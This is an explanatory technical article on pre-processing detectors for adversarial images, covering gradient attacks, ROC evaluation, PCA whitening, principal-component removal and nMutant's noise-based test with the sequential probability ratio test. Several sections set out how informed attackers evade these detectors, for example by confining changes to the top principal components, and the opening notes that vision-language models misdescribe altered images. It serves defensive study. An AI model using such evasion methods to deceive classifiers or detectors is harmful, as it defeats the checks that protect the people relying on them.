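# Pre-processing methods for detecting adversarial images whose pixel changes people cannot see

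## How invisible pixel changes mislead an image classifier, and how a detector is judged

An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network label it wrongly. The alteration, called the adversarial change, can be too small for a person to see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced such images from every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one illustration, the image-recognition network AlexNet labelled a column of altered photographs as ostriches, whatever the photographs showed. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including ones with a different structure or trained on different pictures.

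Newer models still have this weakness. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models that answer questions about images, by altering the images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed altered images, but these examples were selected, so they do not show how often such alterations succeed.

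A defender can either try to build a network that labels adversarial images correctly or add a detector that flags them. Some detectors use pre-processing. They make a changed copy of the incoming image, for instance by adding random noise, and compare the classifier's answers for the copy and the original. In *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) built one such detector, PERT, which adds noise to the parts of an image that vary least across ordinary pictures and checks whether the label changes. Whether such a check succeeds depends largely on how far the attacker has pushed the image past the point where the label switches.

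### From pixels to a label

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for greyscale and three (red, green and blue) for colour. Research in this field often uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as truck and airplane, with 32 × 32 pixels each. CIFAR-10 is the harder of the two, and results on MNIST alone can be misleading about how well a defence works. A third collection, ImageNet, has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

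A classifier takes the list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns each logit zᵢ into exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes, so the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability. If a CIFAR-10 network returns 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog and a total of 0.04 for the other eight classes, the label is "cat".

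An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier switches from one label to another. The boundary between cat and dog, for example, is where the classifier gives those two labels equal probability and every other label a lower one. The attacker needs a small change that moves a clean image (one that no attacker has altered) to the wrong side of this boundary.

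Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why a short route exists by starting with the simplest classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker may change each of n values by at most ε. The score rises most if the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative weight, each by the full ε. If the weights have an average magnitude m, the score then rises by

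ε × m × n.

The limit on each pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the total effect grows with the number of values, n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 96m. A single value of average weight would have to rise by about 96 to have the same effect, but its whole range from black to white is 1.

Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If the 3,072 weights all have magnitude m and the sign of each change is random, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 1.7m. Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST that adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas 51% of digits were still classified correctly under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made them hardly readable. Noise-based detectors rely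 on this difference. A clean image usually keeps its label when some random noise is added, but an image just past a boundary may not.

Researchers disagree about how well the linear explanation applies to real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its basic assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the region around a given image, and found it false. The clean image and its altered version lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. A looser version of the idea has more support. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) moved in a straight line from clean images to adversarial ones and found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

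Rival explanations include a reliance on features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class is vastly larger than the set of images people would put there. On CIFAR-10, they estimate that this set extends along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, so almost any image lies close to it. The cause remains unsettled, but whichever explanation is right, a noise-based detector depends on the boundary being close in a few directions and far away in most.

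### Measuring the size of a change

Two measures of size are common. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values.

L2 size: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity size: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 size is straight-line distance, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The two can rank changes differently. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures, so this change is larger by L-infinity but smaller by L2. Carlini and Wagner point out that neither measure perfectly matches what people notice.

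Researchers usually limit the L-infinity size of the pixel changes to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. At 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined fell from 94.78% accuracy on clean images to 0% under attack. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial images in the training data, helps considerably but does not solve the problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet classifiers trained this way, with accuracy ranging from 71.0% to 79.7% on clean images and from 42.2% to 62.3% under attack at 4/255.

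### Four attacks, and where each one stops

The four attacks below assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier. The attacker can then compute a gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect the loss. The loss measures the network's error and is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks of this sort into those that cause the greatest error within a fixed limit on the change and those that look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent are of the first kind, and L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner are of the second.

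The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y its correct label, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so nearly every pixel value changes by the full ε. Yadav and colleagues print the formula without the sign function, which would make each change proportional to the gradient and leave most pixels almost untouched. They generated their attack images with Foolbox, a software library of standard attacks, so the omission is probably only a misprint.

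The FGSM step has the same length however far away the boundary is. It carries an image well past a nearby boundary, and the attack fails if the boundary is farther away than the step reaches. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 network mislabeled 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so few of those images can have been very close to the boundary.

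Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller length α. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

where L is again the loss. The symbol Π stands for a projection: after each step, any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues started from random points within the limit and found that the loss climbed and then levelled off after a small number of steps. Over 100,000 restarts per image, the final losses were tightly bunched. Nothing in the procedure stops it when the label changes. It continues to raise the loss, and on an ordinary network this tends to carry the image well beyond the boundary. On adversarially trained networks the final losses were much lower, so there the same attack may leave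 an image nearer to the boundary.

The L-BFGS attack is the original method of Szegedy and colleagues and takes its name from a general-purpose optimisation routine. The attacker picks a wrong label l and looks for the smallest L2 change that produces it, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly. The attack therefore minimises a weighted sum,

c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l),

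in which the loss is now low when the network gives the label l, and searches over the constant c for the value that yields the closest adversarial image. The result is approximate, but since the aim is to keep the change small, the image tends to end up just past the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner refined this approach. Their L2 attack, often abbreviated CW, minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( largest other logit − logit of the target class, −κ ).

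When κ = 0, f falls to zero once the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes. Going further would enlarge the change without lowering f, so the search settles at the boundary. The published version repeats the search for 20 values of c, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each. In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could cause wrong labels by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a 2017 study of ten detectors, describes images made with κ = 0 as "only just classified as the target class". Raising κ produces images that lie deeper inside the wrong class.

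These are tendencies, and they don't always hold. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) draws the same division, in which FGSM and PGD use up the whole allowance and Carlini-Wagner usually stays inside it. However, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. A detector that looks for closeness to the boundary should still tend to do better against L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner images than against FGSM and PGD images. Such a detector may work best on the smallest changes, even though people find those hardest to notice.

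### Principal components

A detector can look for closeness to the boundary, and it can also look at the direction of the adversarial change. Principal component analysis (PCA) can describe such directions by finding a new set of axes for a collection of images. The first axis is the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. Each later axis is at right angles to all the earlier ones and follows the greatest remaining variation. These axes are the principal components, and the last ones, along which natural images vary least, are the minor components.

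Four images of two pixels each can illustrate principal components: (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.8). Within each image the two pixels are nearly equal, as neighbouring pixels in photographs usually are. Each pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125, and the covariance between them, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is 0.12. The first principal component is the direction in which both pixels brighten together, with a variance of 0.125 + 0.12 = 0.245. The second is the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens, with a variance of 0.125 − 0.12 = 0.005. The first component accounts for 98% of the total variance.

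Any two-pixel image can be described by its position on each of these two axes. If someone raises the first pixel by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05, the position on the first axis stays the same. The whole change appears on the second axis, where the ordinary images hardly differ from one another. A detector can also shift an image's position along the second axis and convert the result back into pixels.

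PCA works the same way on larger images but takes more arithmetic. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so PCA yields 3,072 components. Yadav and colleagues ran it on the 50,000 training images and found most of the variance in the first few components. Salvatore and colleagues also found the variance concentrated in few dimensions. They estimated the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. This ratio is about 1.04 for the two-pixel example and roughly 10 for the natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class. There are therefore thousands of directions in which a small change makes little difference to how a picture looks. Whether attackers' changes concentrate in those directions has to be tested by experiment.

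### Raising an alarm and giving the right label

A detector only has to decide whether an image is adversarial. Recovering the label the image had before the attack is harder, and sometimes necessary. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives the example of a car that reads road signs. If an attacker has altered a stop sign and the car discards the image, the car does not stop where it should. The car also can't simply stop whenever the detector flags an image, because the altered sign may have been a speed limit. For many other uses, rejecting the image may be enough.

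Detection is attractive because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures by how much. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench, a public ranking, labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly, while the best ordinary network labels 99.5% of clean images correctly. A detector avoids this loss but will reject some clean images.

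### Detection rate, false alarm rate and the ROC curve

The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the rest are missed detections. The false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 adversarial images and 20 of 1,000 clean ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 2%.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are, as well as on these two rates. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, then among 100,000 images the same detector would flag 90 of the 100 adversarial images and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 4% of the alarms would be real. A false alarm rate that looks small in an experiment can therefore be a serious burden in use.

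Many detectors compute a score for each image and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial images but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it averages over the whole curve, including false alarm rates too high for practical use. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore have very different detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1%.

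### What the attacker knows

A detection rate also depends on what the attacker knows about the detector, which is separate from the knowledge of the classifier that the four attacks above assume. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* distinguishes three cases.

The unaware attacker ("zero-knowledge" in the literature) attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. This is the weakest test, so a detector that fails it does not need further testing. The informed attacker ("perfect-knowledge" or "adaptive") knows the detector and its parameters, and searches for an image that both misleads the classifier and evades the detector. In practice, the attacker writes a new loss function that covers both goals and minimises it. An obvious but poor choice of function can make a weak detector appear strong.

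The limited-knowledge attacker falls between the two, and knows the detection scheme and how the defender trained it but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute on separate data, make images that evade it, and try them on the real system, since adversarial images that fool one network often fool others. Testing against this attacker is informative only when the detector stops unaware attackers and fails against informed ones. Informed attackers evaded all ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, including some that had caught nearly every image from an unaware attacker.

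## Looking for the changes in an image's minor principal components

Ordinary images vary so little in their minor principal components that even a small adversarial change there should stand out. Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector on this idea in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2017, first posted in 2016). The detector needs only the image's pixels and a PCA of the training images, not the classifier.

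### Whitening an image

The defender first centres the training images on zero by subtracting their average from each one, then computes the covariance matrix C and factors it as C = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal components. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the variances of the training images along those components (the eigenvalues), from largest to smallest.

For a new image x, with x̄ as the average training image, the detector computes

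w = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − x̄).

Multiplying by Uᵀ gives the image's position along each component, and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) divides each position by the training images' standard deviation along that component. Each entry of w is therefore measured in standard deviations. This operation is called whitening because it gives every component the same variance, 1, much as white noise has equal power at every frequency.

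The detector then computes the variance among the last entries of w for that one image. This variance is its only score, and the detector flags the image as adversarial if the score is high. On CIFAR-10, the score uses entries 2,500 onward, which are the last 573 of the 3,072 components.

The two-pixel images used earlier to explain PCA show the effect of the division. Their variances along the two components were 0.245 and 0.005, so the standard deviations are about 0.495 and 0.071. Raising one pixel by 0.05 and lowering the other by 0.05 moves an image 0.071 along the second component, which is one standard deviation. Raising both pixels by 0.05 moves it the same L2 distance along the first component, which is only 0.14 standard deviations. After whitening, the change along the second component is seven times as large as the change along the first.

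The effect grows with the number of components. Suppose the training images have a standard deviation of 0.001 along each of the last 573 components, and an attacker shifts an image by 0.003 along each of them, in either direction. The L2 size of this change is 0.003 × √573, or about 0.07, which is much smaller than the 1.74 from changing every value by 8/255. Yet each whitened entry moves by 3, and the score rises from about 1 to about 10. Whitening magnifies any unusual fine detail, so the detector could presumably flag images from a noisy camera too.

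### Results against two simple attacks

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images. They made the adversarial images using the fast gradient sign method with a step of 10/255 and an iterative attack with steps of 1/255. They targeted a randomly chosen wrong label in each attack and kept an image only if the classifier gave that label a probability above 50%.

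| Image collection | Entries in the score | AUROC, fast gradient sign | AUROC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 700 to 784 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 to 3,072 | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 to 12,288 | 100% | 92.4% |

The fast gradient sign images were easy to detect because every one had a score more than ten standard deviations from the average for clean images. On MNIST the gap exceeded ten billion standard deviations, which is extreme enough to need an explanation. The results for the iterative attack are good but harder to judge, since Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate.

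They also tried to make adversarial images that would pass the test. Let v be the score of the altered image, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of clean images. They added two terms to the attacker's loss:

−log(μ + σ − v) − log(v − μ + σ).

One of these terms grows without limit as v approaches μ + σ, and the other as v approaches μ − σ, so the search has to keep the score within one standard deviation of the clean average. Under this constraint, the search produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. This search was not tried on Tiny-ImageNet.

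This failed attack is weaker evidence than it looks. If clean scores followed a bell curve, about a third of clean images would fall outside the range the attack had to stay within. A real attacker would only need to stay below the alarm threshold, which is easier. The attack may also have failed because of the loss function Hendrycks and Gimpel chose. They warned that later attacks might bypass their detectors completely, and they recommended combining several detectors.

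### The empty border of MNIST digits

Carlini and Wagner re-tested the detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, using their own L2 attack. For each principal component, they compared the average absolute coefficients of clean and adversarial images. On MNIST, the averages were similar for the first components and very different for the last, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had found. The detector also caught attackers on MNIST who did not know about it.

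They traced the difference to the border of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 grid, and the pixels around the edge are almost always zero. The last 74 components therefore consist mainly of border pixels, and together they account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. A typical attack brightens some of these pixels slightly, and whitening then divides the change along each component by that component's standard deviation, which is close to zero. If a component has a variance of 10⁻³⁰, its standard deviation is 10⁻¹⁵, and a shift of 10/255 along it is about 40 trillion standard deviations.

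This probably explains the figure of ten billion. The MNIST score uses 85 entries, and 74 of them belong to these nearly empty components. Checking for grey pixels in the border might have worked just as well.

Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no empty border, and concluded that the detector works only on MNIST. The attacks differed greatly in size, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the AUROC of 92.8%. A step of 10/255 in every value has an L2 size of about 2.17. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack made changes with an L2 size of 0.43. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed only 0.169 on average against an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

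A change adds variance to the score in proportion to the square of its size. If all three attacks spread their changes over the components in the same way, the Carlini-Wagner attack would add about 1/165 as much variance as the single large step and about 1/6 as much as the iterative attack. This comparison is only rough because the networks were different. Carlini and Wagner compared average coefficients and gave no AUROC for the original score on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show how well the detector would still perform there.

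### Attackers who leave the minor components alone

An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by searching only for changes along the first k components. These changes leave the last entries of w, and therefore the score, the same as in the clean image. The attack works only if a small enough change exists within those k components. Carlini and Wagner found that one does, and the detector missed the resulting images.

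Carlini and Wagner examined a related defence by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, in which the classifier receives only the first K principal components, to see how much harder the restriction makes an attack. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such networks on MNIST, with K between 9 and 784. The network with 25 components was the hardest to attack and required nearly three times as large a change as the network with all 784.

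These were simple networks that treat the input as a list of numbers. Almost any undefended convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, was harder to attack than they were. Carlini and Wagner then reduced images to their first K components, converted them back to pixels and trained a convolutional network on the result. This network was no more robust than an undefended one. The original finding is still influential, however, and *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) cites it as one reason for using PCA as a defensive filter.

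Recent measurements also suggest that attackers have many directions to choose from. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found the nearest point on the decision boundary for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then repeated the search, each time looking only in directions at right angles to all those already found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and on an ordinary network the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. On an adversarially trained network, they became noticeable at about the twentieth.

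Blocking a few dozen directions would therefore not force an attacker to make visible changes. However, Paiton and colleagues did not choose their directions by principal component, so it is still unclear how much avoiding the last 573 components on CIFAR-10 would hinder an attacker.

### Where the changes lie

The detector works if the adversarial change in the minor components is large compared with the usual variation of clean images there, even if most of the change lies in other components. Yadav and colleagues cited the stronger claim, that most of the change lies in the minor components, as a reason for PERT to add its noise to them.

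*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) tested the stronger claim directly on twelve networks, three for each of four training sets. Two of these sets were versions of CIFAR-10, and the others contained house numbers and a larger mixture of CIFAR-like pictures. For 10,000 images per network, the study used a variant of DeepFool, an attack that moves an image towards the nearest boundary in short steps, and divided each change among the principal components:

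- The top components, which explain 70% of the variance in the training images, received less than about 1% of the change.
- The middle components, which explain the next 29%, received the largest share per component.
- The lowest components, which explain the last 1%, received little individually but generally 40% to 80% in total.

The last figure depends on the study's choice to sum absolute values, which gives weight to many tiny changes. Suppose ten components each change by 1 and 2,000 others each change by 0.01. The 2,000 then account for two-thirds of the total by absolute value but only 2% of the squared L2 norm. The results clearly show that attacks avoid the top components, but they are weaker evidence that attacks concentrate on the very last ones.

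An earlier analysis, *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), also attributed part of the networks' vulnerability to nearby decision boundaries along the middle components, from 100 to 1,000. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 score starts at a component well beyond that range.

Studies of spatial frequency have found a similar pattern. In natural photographs, the first principal components are mostly broad patterns of light and dark, while the last ones are mostly fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that the adversarial changes for an ordinarily trained network were spread evenly over all frequencies. Natural images have most of their variation at low frequencies, so fine detail makes up a larger share of the adversarial changes than of the images themselves. Whitening relies on this difference. But filtering out the high frequencies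 did not make networks robust, because an attacker can also find harmful changes at low frequencies.

The frequencies at which a network is vulnerable also depend on the images it was trained on. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found marked differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on collections derived from ImageNet. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to changes at both low and high frequencies, whereas Tiny-ImageNet networks are much more vulnerable at low ones. A detector that checks only fine detail may therefore be easier to evade on larger photographs.

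The same idea applies to the values inside a network. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, ran PCA on the 512 values that a CIFAR-10 network computes just before its final answer. The first nine components alone gave 94.1% classification accuracy, while the other 503 gave 20.5%. Yet fast gradient sign images varied more than clean ones even along components that explained little variance. The Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of how unusual a data point is, increases with this extra variation because its square is the sum of the squared whitened coefficients.

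Applying PCA to a network's inner layers worked poorly against a stronger attack. Li and Li built a detector from a chain of simple classifiers, each using the principal components of one inner layer. When Carlini and Wagner tested it on CIFAR-10 with their own attack, the first classifier detected 56% of adversarial images with a 40% false alarm rate, and the whole chain rejected 98% of clean images.

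*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) still draws on these ideas. It compares the differences between neighbouring pixels with the overall size of the pixel values. The resulting number should be small for a photograph, whose sharp differences lie mostly along edges, and large when an attack has added fine noise everywhere. The detector is designed for attacks that use the full allowed change of 16/255 per value, which is four times the usual limit on ImageNet. An attack designed to make the smallest possible change would be a harder test.

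*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) instead uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. PCA-based pooling of the detector's measurements separated clean and adversarial images better on average than the other pooling methods tested. PCA therefore still seems useful for detection, but this result is not evidence about whether adversarial changes lie in the minor components of the pixels.

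### Removing components until the label changes

PCA can also show how stable a classifier's label is. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) applied PCA to each image separately, so the method needs no training images. They treated the image's rows as the data points, which gives 224 components for an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels. They then rebuilt the picture from its first k components and lowered k until the classifier's label changed. The value of k at that point and the probability of the label, p, form the image's "(k, p) point".

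They tested three image networks with DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and JSMA, which alters a few pixels strongly. For each of the nine combinations, they used 100 adversarial images and 128 clean ones, and trained a small classifier to separate the two kinds by their (k, p) points. Its accuracy averaged 94.81% on the combination of attack and network it was trained on, and 93.36% on other combinations. They used only clean images that the networks had labelled correctly, which probably made the task easier. They did not test FGSM or PGD.

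In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) repeated the experiment with those two attacks added, using 500 images from ten ImageNet classes and the network ResNet-18. The table shows how accurately a simple linear classifier separated clean from adversarial images by their (k, p) points.

| Attack | Limit or setting (ε) | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
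| Carlini-Wagner | none | 99.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 and 0.1 | 83.5% and 84.5% |
| PGD | 0.01 and 0.05 | 79.5% and 58.5% |
| FGSM | 0.03, 0.1 and 0.5 | 69.5%, 64.0% and 81.0% |

Gupte and colleagues called the earlier results "highly optimistic". The attacks rank from easiest to hardest to detect in nearly the reverse of their order with the whitening detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score caught every large FGSM step but seems to have been ineffective against the much smaller Carlini-Wagner changes, which the (k, p) point detects best.

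This is probably because the (k, p) point depends on how close the image lies to the decision boundary. Gupte and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner attack typically raises the wrong class's logit just above the correct one's and changes the other logits little. The correct label still ranked second in 96.4% of these images. Removing a few components was enough to reverse the order, and on ResNet-18 the first new label to appear was correct for every Carlini-Wagner image. On VGG-11, an older network, this happened for 83.4% of them. FGSM changed many logits at once, and with a limit of 0.03 the first new label was correct only 28.1% of the time.

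An attacker could probably weaken this signal by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class, for instance by raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Gupte and colleagues suspected that an informed attacker could bypass their method, but did not test this.

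## Counting how often the label changes under random noise

Like removing principal components until the label changes, adding random noise can show how close an image lies to a decision boundary, but it needs no PCA. If an image lies just past a boundary, some of its noisy copies should land on the other side and receive a different label. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, built a detector called nMutant on this idea. nMutant uses only the classifier's labels, so the defender does not need access to the network's internals.

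### Label-change rates in nMutant

nMutant makes many copies of the incoming image and applies a small random change, or test perturbation, to each one. The changes should look realistic, such as different lighting or a covered rectangle. The sensitivity of an image x is the share of copies whose label differs from the label of x itself:

κ(x) = (copies with a different label) / (all copies).

Wang and colleagues measured κ on MNIST and CIFAR-10. From each collection they drew 500 clean images that the network labelled correctly. They also made up to 500 adversarial images with each attack, and then 1,000 copies of every image. With the weakest test perturbations, the average rates on CIFAR-10 were:

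- clean images with the correct label: at most 24.2%, the upper end of a 99% confidence interval
- Carlini-Wagner images: 54.1%
- JSMA images: 69.3%
- fast gradient sign images: 62.0%
- images that the network mislabelled without any attack: 42.3%

The gap is too wide to be chance, since the largest margin of error among the adversarial groups was about six percentage points. But clean images often changed labels too, so a detector has to allow many label changes before it flags an image.

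On MNIST the rates were much lower. With the weakest test perturbations, the label changed in 0.13% of copies of clean images and 10.41% of copies of Carlini-Wagner images, or 80 times as often. With perturbations ten times as strong, the rates were 6.31% and 27.07%, or about four times as often. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended weak perturbations, even though they change fewer labels.

They proposed that the gap arises because the network labels most points near any image correctly, and adversarial images are rare exceptions. A random step from either a clean or an adversarial image therefore usually leads to a correctly labelled point, so the clean image's label stays the same while the adversarial image's label changes.

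This explanation doesn't fit the MNIST results, where about 90% of the noisy copies of Carlini-Wagner images kept the wrong label. If nearly all the points around an adversarial image had the correct label, nearly all its copies should have changed label. It seems more likely that the wrong label covers a sizeable region and the image lies near its edge, so the noise moves only some of the copies outside it.

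### The sequential probability ratio test

Running the classifier on 1,000 copies of every image would take a lot of computation and is often unnecessary. If the label changes in eight of the first ten copies, the remaining 990 are unlikely to change the result. nMutant therefore uses the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald described in a 1947 book. The test examines one copy at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. APERT uses a modified version of SPRT.

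The SPRT compares two hypotheses about the probability that a copy's label changes. Under the first, this probability is a low value p₀, as for a clean image. Under the second, it is a higher value p₁. After n copies, c of which have changed label, the test computes

ratio = [ p₁ᶜ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶜ ] / [ p₀ᶜ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶜ ].

The numerator is the probability of the observed results if the true rate is p₁, and the denominator is their probability if the rate is p₀. The ratio starts at 1. Every label change multiplies it by p₁/p₀, which is more than 1, and every unchanged label multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is slightly less than 1.

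The defender also chooses two error bounds. α is the acceptable probability of flagging an image whose true rate is p₀, and β is the acceptable probability of passing an image whose true rate is p₁. These set the stopping thresholds:

- flag the image when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α or more
- pass the image when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) or less
- otherwise, make another copy

With α = β = 0.05, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Any series of results that ends at the upper threshold is at least 19 times as probable under p₁ as under p₀. The total probability of these series is at most 1 under p₁, so it is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%, under p₀. By the same argument, the probability of ending at the lower threshold under p₁ is also at most 1/19. The test eventually stops with probability 1.

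These bounds apply to label-change rates, so they do not guarantee that the detector catches 95% of adversarial images. If an attacker pushes an image so far past the boundary that its label almost never changes under noise, the test will correctly measure a low rate and accept the image as clean. Neither bound applies to rates between p₀ and p₁.

### An example with the MNIST settings

nMutant sets p₀ and p₁ from the behaviour of clean images alone, because the rate for a new kind of attack is unknown in advance. κ₁ is the upper end of the confidence interval for the clean images' average rate. A multiplier μ, greater than 1, sets how far above κ₁ the rate has to be. The test then uses

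p₀ = μκ₁ − σ and p₁ = μκ₁ + σ, with σ = (μ − 1)κ₁.

On MNIST, κ₁ is 0.0017. With μ = 2, σ is also 0.0017, so p₀ = 0.0017 and p₁ = 0.0051. Each label change multiplies the ratio by 0.0051/0.0017 = 3, and each unchanged label multiplies it by 0.9949/0.9983 ≈ 0.9966.

Suppose the label changes at the 10th, 25th and 40th copies. The ratio is about 2.9 after the 10th copy, 8.3 after the 25th and 23.8 after the 40th. The last value is above 19, so the detector flags the image. Two label changes could never be enough to flag an image, because they raise the ratio to 9 at most.

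Passing an image takes much longer. The ratio has to fall from 1 to 1/19 in steps of 0.34%, which takes 864 unchanged labels in a row. If the label changes once along the way, it takes about 322 more unchanged labels to cancel the effect.

The published results do not match these settings. Wang and colleagues report that clean MNIST images needed an average of 58 copies at μ = 2, with no label changes. After 58 unchanged labels, the ratio would be about 0.82, far above 1/19. An image with a true rate of p₁ would have a 74% chance of producing no label changes in 58 copies, so a test that stopped there could not keep β at 5%. The adversarial images that the detector flagged averaged 1.2 to 1.9 label changes, depending on the attack, although the formula requires at least three.

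The CIFAR-10 results have the same problem. At κ₁ = 0.2418 and μ = 1.04, the formula requires at least 114 copies to pass an image and at least 39 label changes to flag one. The reported averages are 24 copies and about 13 label changes.

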